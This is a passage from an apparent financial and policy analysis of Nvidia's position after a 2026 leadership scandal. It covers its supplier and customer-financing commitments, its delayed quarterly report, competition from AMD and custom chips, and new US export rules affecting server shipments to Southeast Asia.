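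The commitments are large even for Nvidia. If its revenue reaches $741 billion in fiscal 2028 and its gross margin stays at about 71.5%, its products will cost about $211 billion to make that year. The commitments equal about 22 months of spending at that rate, though Kerravala says the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Nvidia made these commitments before the scandal, so although investors could take the 40% increase as a sign of firm customer orders, it only shows what Nvidia expected in October. If customers left, Nvidia would probably cut prices to find other buyers before giving up capacity at TSMC.

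Nvidia also depends on four customers for about half of its revenue, with each accounting for 11% to 13%. At the latest quarter's sales, each one spends roughly $13 billion to $15 billion a quarter. AMD's total revenue in its record quarter was $13.4 billion, so AMD would have to roughly double its revenue to replace Nvidia as the supplier to just one of them.

The loss of one of these four customers would soon be obvious in Nvidia's results. But some of them may be server makers that each supply several cloud companies. A cloud company that buys through them could then reduce its orders without ever appearing in Nvidia's list of large customers.

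### The missing quarterly report

Nvidia's full quarterly report, the 10-Q, should contain much more about these risks, including any that the investigations have created. Nvidia usually files it with the SEC on the day it announces its results. This time it said the report would follow in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

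On 1 December Kress told a UBS conference that the quarterly report was well advanced and "we do still expect, of course, to be on time". She said Nvidia had needed "to work through a little bit more of our risks". Three days later Nvidia missed the deadline for the first time since 2006, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reported, so investors do not yet have the company's formal account of how the investigations could affect its business.

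In a short notice explaining the delay of its 10-Q, Nvidia wrote that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy required. It counted this as a material weakness in its financial controls. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reported that the board's investigation now also covers Ajay Puri, the former head of Nvidia's worldwide sales organisation, and his relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro.

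Nvidia has also withdrawn its earlier assurance that its controls worked, along with the one from its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The sales figures may still be correct, because a company can have accurate accounts despite poor controls. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused a misstatement in any accounts it had already issued.

Nvidia said in the notice that it is re-examining certain shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan, and how it accounted for them, according to *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Nvidia gave no value for these shipments. If they are large and Nvidia has to change its accounts, some of its past growth could turn out to have come from sales it should not have made.

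Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought the delay was most likely due to disclosures that Nvidia had to add after Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress. In that case, he said, it would not matter much. Investors would worry more if Nvidia had to restate earlier results, which could also change its outlook. Luria's explanation fits Kress's remark about risks, but she had expected to file on time just three days before the notice, so her other assurances that week deserve some caution.

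### How Nvidia helps customers pay

An AI data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything. The largest cloud companies can pay for much of this from their profits, but neoclouds and AI developers usually have to raise money from investors and lenders. Nvidia helps them raise it in several ways.

Nvidia buys shares in companies that use its chips. Suppose it invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on computing power. A cloud company buys Nvidia servers to supply that capacity, so part of Nvidia's investment returns as revenue. Nvidia gains from both the shares and the sales if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the shares lose their value and the orders stop.

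Nvidia also rents computing power from cloud companies and leases data centres. It had committed $102 billion to these deals as of 25 October, according to EconoTimes. Renting to Nvidia gives a neocloud reliable income, which makes it easier for the company to borrow money and buy more Nvidia chips.

Finally, Nvidia has given guarantees worth $118 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Kress had described a structure for neoclouds in which Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum amount. Lenders can then count on some income even if the neocloud finds fewer customers than it hoped. Guarantees appeal to Nvidia because they can bring in orders without costing anything at first.

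Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Supplies ($390 billion) and leases and cloud services ($102 billion) already account for $492 billion of that, so the total apparently leaves out most of the guarantees. This would make sense, because Nvidia expects to pay its suppliers and its rent, but has to pay on a guarantee only if the party it backs defaults.

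Kress argued in August that the investments would bring excellent returns and that Nvidia's risk was limited. One reason she gave was that Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so another customer can use them if a partner changes its plans. That is a good argument if one neocloud fails during a shortage, but a much weaker one if many fail at once, because Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees when few others wanted the machines.

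AI developers are a large part of this risk. Kress expected them to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, which would be about $185 billion on the November forecast. Much of that business depends on whether investors keep funding the developers.

### The neoclouds and the resignation

On the 17 November call, Kress promised that Nvidia's "commitment to customers, partners, and shareholders will not change". She also said its stance on financing neoclouds had not changed. Some investors had doubted that the financing deals would continue without Jensen Huang.

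CoreWeave's shares fell almost 7% on 12 November, the day he resigned, while AMD's and Broadcom's rose. CoreWeave is a large Nvidia customer, so its shares would be expected to fall if investors feared for Nvidia's financing. A bet on Nvidia's competitors would not easily explain the fall. But CoreWeave had published its own results by 11 November, so some investors may have been reacting to those.

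Nebius, another neocloud, is sometimes mentioned alongside it, but Nebius's shares fell after the company reported its own results, so the fall is poor evidence of the resignation's effect. Investors would have reacted to those results whoever was running Nvidia.

In October, before the scandal, Jensen Huang said that demand for neoclouds was booming but capital remained scarce (IT-Times, 2026, *Nvidia-CEO Jensen Huang*). If a neocloud orders fewer chips in 2027, the drop may therefore be unrelated to the scandal.

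### How tighter financing would reduce orders

Suppose a neocloud has $2 billion of its own and can afford $560 million a year in interest. With a guarantee from Nvidia, lenders charge it 7%, so it can borrow $8 billion and spend $10 billion on a data centre. Without the guarantee, they charge 10%, and the same interest payments cover a loan of only $5.6 billion. It then has $7.6 billion to spend and orders about a quarter fewer chips, even though its opinion of Nvidia hasn't worsened.

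The scandal could have caused this if a new chief executive had stopped giving guarantees, but that danger mostly passed when Jensen Huang returned on 23 November. Lenders may still trust Nvidia's guarantees less, because a guarantee is worth less if the company behind it becomes less creditworthy. In late November S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade because Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in its management and board, Inquisitr reported. Nvidia's late quarterly report may also reduce lenders' trust.

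For now this effect is probably small. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, so the guarantees amount to less than two quarters' profit. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, and could reduce those payouts if it needed to support its customers. Lenders might charge a little more after a modest downgrade, but they would have little reason to doubt that Nvidia could pay.

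Even a serious tightening of credit would have a limited effect at first. If half of the $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses comes from buyers who need loans, and all of them cut their orders by 25%, Nvidia would lose about $6 billion a quarter, or 5% of its revenue. While demand exceeds supply, it could sell many of those chips to hyperscalers, so its total sales might barely fall. The damage would be serious if hyperscalers also slowed their spending and no other buyers were waiting for the chips.

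If Nvidia lost orders because neoclouds couldn't borrow enough to buy its servers, AMD would gain little. Those neoclouds would usually have trouble borrowing for AMD's servers too, unless AMD's were much cheaper or AMD offered guarantees of its own. AMD has much less room than Nvidia to finance its customers, because it has less cash and has already made other guarantees.

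## Whether large buyers can move orders to AMD, and whether they did

Several of the largest buyers of AI chips were using AMD's accelerators before the scandal, and AMD expected to sell them many more in 2027. Press reports up to early December do not appear to name any buyer that moved an order from Nvidia to AMD after 8 November, when Nvidia's board opened its investigation.

### The case for a second supplier

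Chester Spatt, the finance professor, expected buyers to become reluctant to rely on one source because of the risk. A cloud company that gets nearly all its accelerators from Nvidia suffers if Nvidia has a design flaw, loses an export licence or loses its chief executive. Bret Greenstein of West Monroe told Ortutay and Huamani that Nvidia "did not create that demand", so buyers would still want chips whatever happened to Nvidia, and competitors could supply them.

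Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital agreed that demand was "not going down", Xinhua reported, but he expected buyers to switch only if another company's chips became better than Nvidia's. In Spatt's argument, buyers would accept even somewhat worse chips from a second supplier in return for less risk.

The largest cloud companies probably behave more as Spatt expects, because a second supplier also helps them bargain. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75%, so it has room to cut its prices. A customer that spends $13 billion a quarter with Nvidia would save $650 million of that with a 5% discount, and it is more likely to get one if it can credibly buy elsewhere.

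Nvidia's record is the main argument against moving orders to AMD. Jay Aldebert of International Services Inc. told the Associated Press that whenever a competitor released something as good as Nvidia's chip, Nvidia had already brought out a better one. A buyer that spent a year preparing for AMD's current chip might find that Nvidia had released a better one by then.

Some buyers may want a second supplier but be unable to run AMD's chips. Those that can run them may have ordered them long before November 2026, in which case the scandal did not cause the purchase.

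### AMD's sales before the scandal

AMD's latest results cover July to September 2026, before the first reports about Alice Huang. Data centre revenue was $8.546 billion, up 97% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). For the same quarter of 2025, AMD reported $4.3 billion, up 22%.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reported quarter | August–October 2026 | July–September 2026 |
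| Data centre revenue | $107.6bn | $8.5bn |
| Growth from a year earlier | 110% | 97% |
| Guidance for total revenue, next quarter | $130bn | $17bn |
| Forecast revenue growth, following year | about 75% | over 80% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 56% |
| Newest rack system | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios |
| Memory per GPU in that system | 288 GB | 432 GB |

Nvidia's data centre revenue was almost 13 times AMD's, and the gap in accelerators was even wider because AMD's figure includes its EPYC server processors. These were selling well because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). AMD expected its AI revenue to overtake its server processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese account of its call with analysts. Its accelerators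 must therefore have brought in less than half of its $8.5 billion in data centre revenue, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue was at least 25 times that amount.

*엔비디아 내홍 속 AMD 차세대 AI 칩 공세…"추론 성능 30% 앞서* (박, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, citing the research firm Global Market Insights, which gave Nvidia 54.2% and AMD 10% of a $120.2 billion accelerator market in 2025. That would mean Nvidia sold about $65 billion of accelerators, a third of the data centre revenue it reported for nearly the same period. Networking equipment accounts for some of the difference, but surely not for two-thirds of Nvidia's data centre sales, so the estimate understates Nvidia's lead over AMD.

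AMD was nevertheless growing quickly. Its fourth-quarter guidance of $17 billion beat the $16.23 billion that analysts expected, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. For 2027, it forecast that server processor revenue would double and that AI revenue would grow faster than it had predicted three months earlier. Lisa Su gave these forecasts on 3 November, nine days before Jensen Huang resigned. If AMD's sales grow by 80% in 2027, that would match what the company expected before his resignation.

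### Contracts that come with AMD shares

AMD signed its largest contracts before the scandal. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 series. The industry measures such deals by the electricity the computers will draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Wccftech reported that Oracle would install tens of thousands of MI450 chips starting in 2026. Meta signed an agreement for 6 gigawatts in February 2026.

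OpenAI and Meta also each received warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent per share. They earn the shares in stages as they buy more chips, and AMD's share price must also reach certain levels. At AMD's closing price on 27 November, 160 million shares were worth $67 billion. If OpenAI earned them evenly over its 6 gigawatts, it would receive about $11 billion in shares per gigawatt.

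These warrants give OpenAI and Meta a strong reason to complete their AMD purchases regardless of who runs Nvidia. They also make the contracts weaker evidence that buyers prefer AMD's chips, because the warrants are in effect a very large discount paid for by AMD's shareholders.

Like Nvidia, AMD invests in its customers. It has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, according to Wheatley, and in late October it agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta. Nvidia put in $3 billion at the same time. According to Kanchwala's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*, Meta was raising $95 billion for AI infrastructure and expanding its use of both companies' chips.

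*Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the Meta deal on 27 October, two days before The New York Times published its first report of the autumn on Megaspeed's chips. Meta was therefore already spreading its purchases before that report, by buying more from both suppliers.

### Moving the software

A standard AI model may run on AMD's chips with few changes, although people who think customers cannot leave Nvidia usually point to its software. That software, CUDA, is a set of tools for writing programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs, released in 2007. Most AI developers rarely use it directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a kernel, a small program that engineers have tuned for the chip. PyTorch also works with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

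Getting a model to run fast on AMD's chips is harder than getting it to run at all. Large AI developers write their own kernels for the steps that take the most time, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips may be slow on AMD's or fail. Engineers have to rewrite it and check that the model still gives the same answers. Then they run the system on thousands of chips for weeks, because some faults appear only at that scale.

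Buyers can move inference, the running of a finished model, to AMD more easily than training. A training job ties thousands of chips together, and one failure can stop them all. A company that serves a model to users can divide the work among many small groups of chips, so it can move some of the work to AMD and leave the rest on Nvidia.

AI has made the rewriting faster. On the November call, AMD cited Anthropic's account of one engineer who used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running well on a rack of AMD's MI355X chips in a weekend. According to 东方财富网's transcript, AMD also said that a tool in the new ROCm 10 had reduced weeks of tuning to hours by finding bottlenecks and testing fixes.

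The weekend example is impressive, but it is limited evidence that large buyers can easily move to AMD. The MI355X belongs to AMD's previous generation, and getting a model to run on one rack is a small part of moving a service with millions of users. Anthropic also had more practice than most buyers, since it already ran its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and it was working with AMD on ROCm under a multiyear agreement described in AMD's *News Highlights*. A bank or a small cloud company would have neither advantage.

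OpenAI and Microsoft can afford a second supplier far more easily than most of Nvidia's smaller customers can, because much of the cost of switching is fixed. To use invented numbers, if preparing software for AMD's chips cost $50 million, that would add 0.5% to a $10 billion order but 25% to a $200 million one.

Some neoclouds also have financial reasons to stay with Nvidia. Nvidia owns nearly 13% of CoreWeave and has agreed to buy some computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers, Ruchica S reported. AMD would have to offer CoreWeave a very good price to make up for the loss of that support.

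### Racks, memory and speed

Nvidia and AMD now sell whole racks as well as chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and AMD's Helios each connect 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia uses its own NVLink connections, while AMD uses an open standard that runs over Ethernet equipment. Helios also has a double-width frame that Meta designed. A buyer can put both in one building, but if it has laid out the floor, power and cooling for Nvidia's racks, it has to redo some of that work for AMD's.

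AMD therefore plans sites with its customers well ahead. An analyst asked Su whether customers would have the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. She replied that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data centre (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). A new customer in November would have needed a suitable site and chips that AMD had not already promised to someone else.

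Memory is another limit. The MI455X, the GPU in Helios, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, which is 50% more than a Rubin GPU has. The extra memory lets each chip hold a larger model, but AMD needs more of a scarce component for each GPU. Samsung has been the priority supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X since March.

On 12 November AMD introduced the MI450X, which has the same computing power and memory speed as the MI455X but only 288 gigabytes of memory. AMD could make three MI450Xs with the memory needed for two MI455Xs. AMD presented the new chip as a choice for customers with different models and did not describe it as a response to the shortage. Each MI450X would still need as many processor wafers and as much packaging as an MI455X.

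The same day, AMD published test results showing that Helios produced 21,333 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU while running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model. 박 reported that this was up to 30% more than the latest published result for Vera Rubin NVL72. If customers got the same advantage, it would meet Ellerbroek's condition for switching, at least for inference.

But AMD chose and ran the test itself, on a model from January 2025. A buyer would want results for its own models, along with the price and electricity use of each system. Nvidia also keeps improving its software after a product comes out, so a comparison with one published result can go out of date within months. And AMD must have prepared the announcement long before it knew that Jensen Huang would resign that day.

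Helios was also very new. Kovar reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online by early November. In *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026), Su describes Helios as running at Meta, but Reuters reported a week later that Meta was testing early systems. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were only starting to ship Helios in the fourth quarter. Nvidia had already sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter, more than twice AMD's total data centre revenue.

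### What 1% of Nvidia's sales would mean for AMD

A small shift in orders from Nvidia to AMD could raise AMD's revenue substantially. One percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly data centre revenue is $1.08 billion. If buyers spent that with AMD instead, AMD's data centre revenue would rise from $8.55 billion to $9.62 billion, or 12.6%. Its accelerator revenue, which was under $4.3 billion, would rise by more than 25%.

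AMD would probably gain less than this, because buyers usually expect a lower price from the second supplier. If AMD charged 20% less for the same computing power, it would receive about $860 million, which would raise its data centre revenue by 10%.

AMD could hardly have supplied the extra chips in the winter of 2026. It was already short of chips, and 东方财富网 lists wafers, substrates, memory and packaging among the limits on its growth. AMD had $11.5 billion of inventory, and $1.08 billion of sales would use only about $490 million of it at the company's forecast gross margin of 55%. But AMD had built up that inventory for data centre orders it already expected, and some of it must be unfinished chips or products for other markets.

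If a customer left Nvidia during a shortage, AMD could supply it mainly by making an existing customer wait. AMD's total revenue would therefore barely change unless it raised its prices.

AMD looks able to handle the extra orders later in 2027. Su said in Taipei on 6 October that AMD would substantially increase its supply in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). AMD's 2026 revenue should be a little over $50 billion, so growth of 80% would add at least $40 billion. Moving 1% of Nvidia's data centre sales to AMD for a whole year would add another $4.3 billion, roughly a tenth of that growth. AMD also found enough extra supply between August and November to raise its 2027 forecast, so it could plausibly meet this additional demand if customers order early enough.

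A 10% shift would require AMD to fill an extra $10.8 billion of orders a quarter, more than its whole data centre business earned in the summer. Nvidia's customers could not move that much to AMD in 2027 even if they all wanted to.

### Orders after 8 November

The press reported only one large AMD deal from the week of the resignation, Google's 11 November agreement to buy server processors. It did not replace any Nvidia accelerators. Cloud companies usually negotiate such purchases for months, so the talks probably began before the scandal.

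The best evidence that some customers were changing their minds is The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, published the week after Jensen Huang resigned. It reported that chips from smaller rivals were starting to win converts even before he left, and said his departure was likely to reinforce the shift. Its first example is Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres. The report supports the idea that buyers want alternatives, but it dates the start of the shift to before the scandal. Buyers can also change their minds about Nvidia without changing their orders, especially now that Jensen Huang is back.

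Su's known comments on demand and supply date from October and 3 November. She does not appear to have said since then that AMD had won business because of Nvidia's troubles, though she would have gained little by saying so while AMD was short of chips and facing Hunterbrook's allegations. Kress had reported no cancellations at Nvidia.

The lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that no orders moved to AMD. Large buyers negotiate in private, and few would announce that they were leaving Nvidia while waiting for its next delivery. The lack of an announcement is better evidence against a sudden, large shift, because AMD would probably have had to tell investors about a contract on the scale of OpenAI's.

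The clearest sign that the scandal moved orders to AMD would be a large order from a buyer that had previously used only Nvidia, with delivery in late 2027 or 2028. AMD's next results, which it normally publishes in early February, will not settle the question, because fourth-quarter sales will consist almost entirely of chips that customers ordered before November. A higher forecast for 2027 would be better evidence, but AMD had already raised that forecast once for reasons unrelated to the scandal.

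AMD may also gain market share without taking any orders from Nvidia, because its sales are forecast to grow slightly faster in 2027 than Nvidia's over nearly the same period. Nvidia would still add more in dollars, with over $300 billion of new sales compared with a little over $40 billion for AMD.

### Custom chips as the other alternative

Nvidia names Google, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors in its annual filings, although all three buy its chips. Google and Amazon use their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, and rent them to customers.

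Google and Amazon can respond to doubts about Nvidia by making more of their own chips. They have already written software and fitted out data centres for those chips, so they avoid most of the switching costs they would face with AMD. They also avoid paying AMD's profit margin, though they pay design partners such as Broadcom. Consistent with this, neither company is among the five lead customers Su named for Helios, although her list may not have been complete.

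AMD has a better chance with buyers whose own chips are less established. Microsoft and Meta both design accelerators, but they were among the first to install Helios. Oracle has no comparable chip of its own, so AMD would be the obvious choice if Oracle wanted to buy less from Nvidia.

According to 东方财富网, buyers weigh the cost of a custom chip against flexibility and how quickly they can get a system running. A custom chip can be cheaper because its designers leave out whatever the buyer doesn't need, but the buyer must first pay for the design. If the design cost $500 million and saved $5,000 a chip, to use invented figures, the buyer would need 100,000 chips to break even. Google can easily use that many, but most companies can't. A GPU is also safer if AI developers change how they build models, because engineers can reprogram it for a wider range of work.

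Companies that cannot design their own chips can rent Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and it also trains models on Amazon's Trainium. An AI developer that grew wary of Nvidia in November 2026 could do the same on a smaller scale, without buying racks or preparing a building. For such a developer, Google is at least as strong an alternative as AMD, provided Google has TPUs to spare.

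If Nvidia loses business, custom chips are therefore likely to take at least as much of it as AMD does, particularly among the largest cloud companies. AMD can still earn some revenue when buyers choose custom chips. Kovar reported that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC processors to manage the accelerators in the first systems built around its own chip. These host processors prepare data and assign work to the accelerators, but they bring in far less money than accelerators do.

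## Sales in Southeast Asia, tighter export rules and China's own chipmakers

Nvidia can lose sales in Southeast Asia even if customers there still want its chips, because many shipments to the region have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. A week later, Nvidia was reportedly holding back servers that buyers in four countries had already ordered. This is the clearest case of disrupted orders since the scandal began. AMD needs the same licences, so it cannot simply fill those orders instead.

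### The paused shipments

The first report came from Taiwan on 23 November, when DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA晶片轉運疑雲 美國擴大調查、東南亞供應鏈急踩煞車* (2026) said that suppliers of Nvidia servers had paused some shipments to Southeast Asia because of tighter export controls. Three days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not release their orders, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

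The Financial Times reported the halt, citing three people familiar with the matter, but it was unclear whether Nvidia had stopped the shipments for good or only while it worked out how to comply with the new rule. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) described the orders as held while compliance reviews continued, which suggests a pause. Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), and there is no public figure for the number or value of the servers.

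When a server order is held rather than cancelled, Nvidia may already have been paid for the chips, because it normally sells its accelerators to the server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro. At first the server maker bears most of the cost, since it has bought parts for a machine it can't deliver. Nvidia loses revenue later if the server maker has unsold stock and orders fewer chips.

### What the new rule covers

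The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November. It creates two licence requirements that matter for Nvidia's sales in the region.

One rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore still equip its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

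The other requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), which would fill about 95 standard eight-GPU servers.

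That is very little for a company training a large AI model. If the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported were all H100s, they would total about 180 times the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Based on Nvidia's and AMD's published speeds, a single Vera Rubin or Helios rack scores between 10 million and 14 million.

Data centre owners can't easily avoid the rule by splitting customers between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. An owner whose chips arrived for a permitted use still needs a licence before renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

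The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products to online shoppers. Some shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

Before this rule, export controls depended mainly on who owned the chips. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries had needed a licence for advanced chips even outside China since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Alibaba would have needed a licence to buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from Megaspeed. The new rule closes that gap for all but small rentals.

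The rule might also expose companies to penalties for past business they thought was lawful, if BIS successfully argued that some earlier remote access arrangements had needed licences all along. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of that earlier access "contestable".

### Why the rule gives AMD little advantage

The rule applies equally to AMD, because its leading accelerators fall into the same technical categories as Nvidia's. A Malaysian neocloud that can't get its Nvidia servers will also need a licence for AMD's, and a Chinese company seeking computing power abroad faces the same threshold on either company's chips.

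AMD may still lose less business than Nvidia, though that would not bring it any new orders. Its main customers for Helios are Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, all American companies that are exempt from the requirement for the five countries. Nvidia sells to those companies too, but it also has many neocloud customers around the world.

American cloud companies benefit more clearly. A bank in Jakarta that wants AI computing power may find the local neocloud waiting for a licence while Amazon, Google and Microsoft can still add chips in the region. If the bank rents from Microsoft, Nvidia may well still supply the chips and lose no sales. If it rents Google's TPUs, the business goes to Google and its design partners. AMD gains only when the cloud company chooses AMD accelerators for the extra work.

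AMD might benefit if the scandal led officials to grant licences for its chips more readily than for Nvidia's. Officials could do this because they have wide discretion when reviewing applications case by case, but there is no sign of it so far.

### Whether the scandal caused the rule

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Its timing and scope suggest a connection but don't prove one. BIS released the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned. It covers Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and restricts the kind of renting that Megaspeed did for Alibaba.

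But the government had been concerned about these practices for much longer. The law firm Wiley Rein called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and officials are very unlikely to have drafted it in three days. The May guidance had already addressed Chinese companies' operations abroad.

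There are other suspected cases in the region besides Megaspeed. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, a large share of the few hundred megawatts in Thailand. In Singapore, prosecutors have accused the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Both cases would have given BIS reason to put these countries on its list even without any affair involving Nvidia's chief executive.

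*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the government's explanation of the rule, says companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) It does not mention Nvidia. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to release it, which is unusual for an export regulation and suggests that senior officials outside the Commerce Department wanted it.

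The scandal probably affected when the rule came out, and perhaps how strict it was. Morrison Foerster says people had generally expected only some of the changes, and the others could be a late reaction to the news. The basic plan to restrict remote access almost certainly predates the scandal. The scandal is therefore only partly responsible for the sales Nvidia loses because of the rule, and Nvidia might have lost many of them in 2027 anyway.

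### Chip tracking and further controls

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to use location-tracking software. The Straits Times called this a major shift in how Nvidia approached export restrictions.

One way to check a server's location is to measure how quickly it answers a computer in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the server must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.

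Tracking would make it harder for a buyer to claim that chips were in a warehouse in Malaysia when they were in Inner Mongolia. It would not locate chips that smugglers had disconnected from the internet, although Nvidia could notice that they had stopped responding. It also would not reveal remote access, because the chips in those cases really are in Malaysia. To find out who is using them, Nvidia would need the data centre's customer records.

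Some buyers may object to software that reports on their equipment, and AMD could appeal to them if it did not require anything similar. AMD would lose that advantage if Congress made tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, whoever made them.

Congress was considering stricter chip controls in early December as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). As the title suggests, much depended on the president, whose administration had not consistently tightened controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China easier by having officials review licence applications for certain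 chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

Taiwan's economics ministry is considering wider restrictions on exports of advanced chips and consulting the industry, according to Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*. Taiwanese companies supply many of the servers for both Nvidia and AMD, so new paperwork there could delay deliveries well beyond Southeast Asia.

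### Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia

Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% from the year before, EconoTimes reported. That is equal to more than half of the company's worldwide data centre revenue of $193.7 billion in nearly the same period. The new rule would badly hurt Nvidia if all those chips had stayed in Singapore.

Most Nvidia products billed to Singapore were shipped elsewhere. An international company may be billed in Singapore but have its servers delivered to Texas. According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%.

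Nvidia now counts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which may not be where the chips end up. If Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers from Gigabyte, Nvidia's direct customer may be Gigabyte, and the sale then counts as Taiwanese. In the quarter to 25 October, customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $30.3 billion, more than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. Some of those chips will have gone to Southeast Asia, but the figure doesn't show how many. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 4 December 2026) covered the late quarterly report, which is unlikely to settle the question if it uses the same method.

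Trade records for individual companies are more useful, though incomplete. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres, the California server maker that also appears in Hunterbrook's report on AMD, shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia. Faisal takes this figure from a CBS News investigation, which described Aivres as controlled by a Chinese company. The US government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing.

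| Figure | Period | What it measures | Why it differs from Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| $104bn | 2025 | Revenue booked through Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary | Most of the chips go to other countries |
| $30.3bn | August–October 2026 | Revenue from customers based in Taiwan | They ship servers all over the world |
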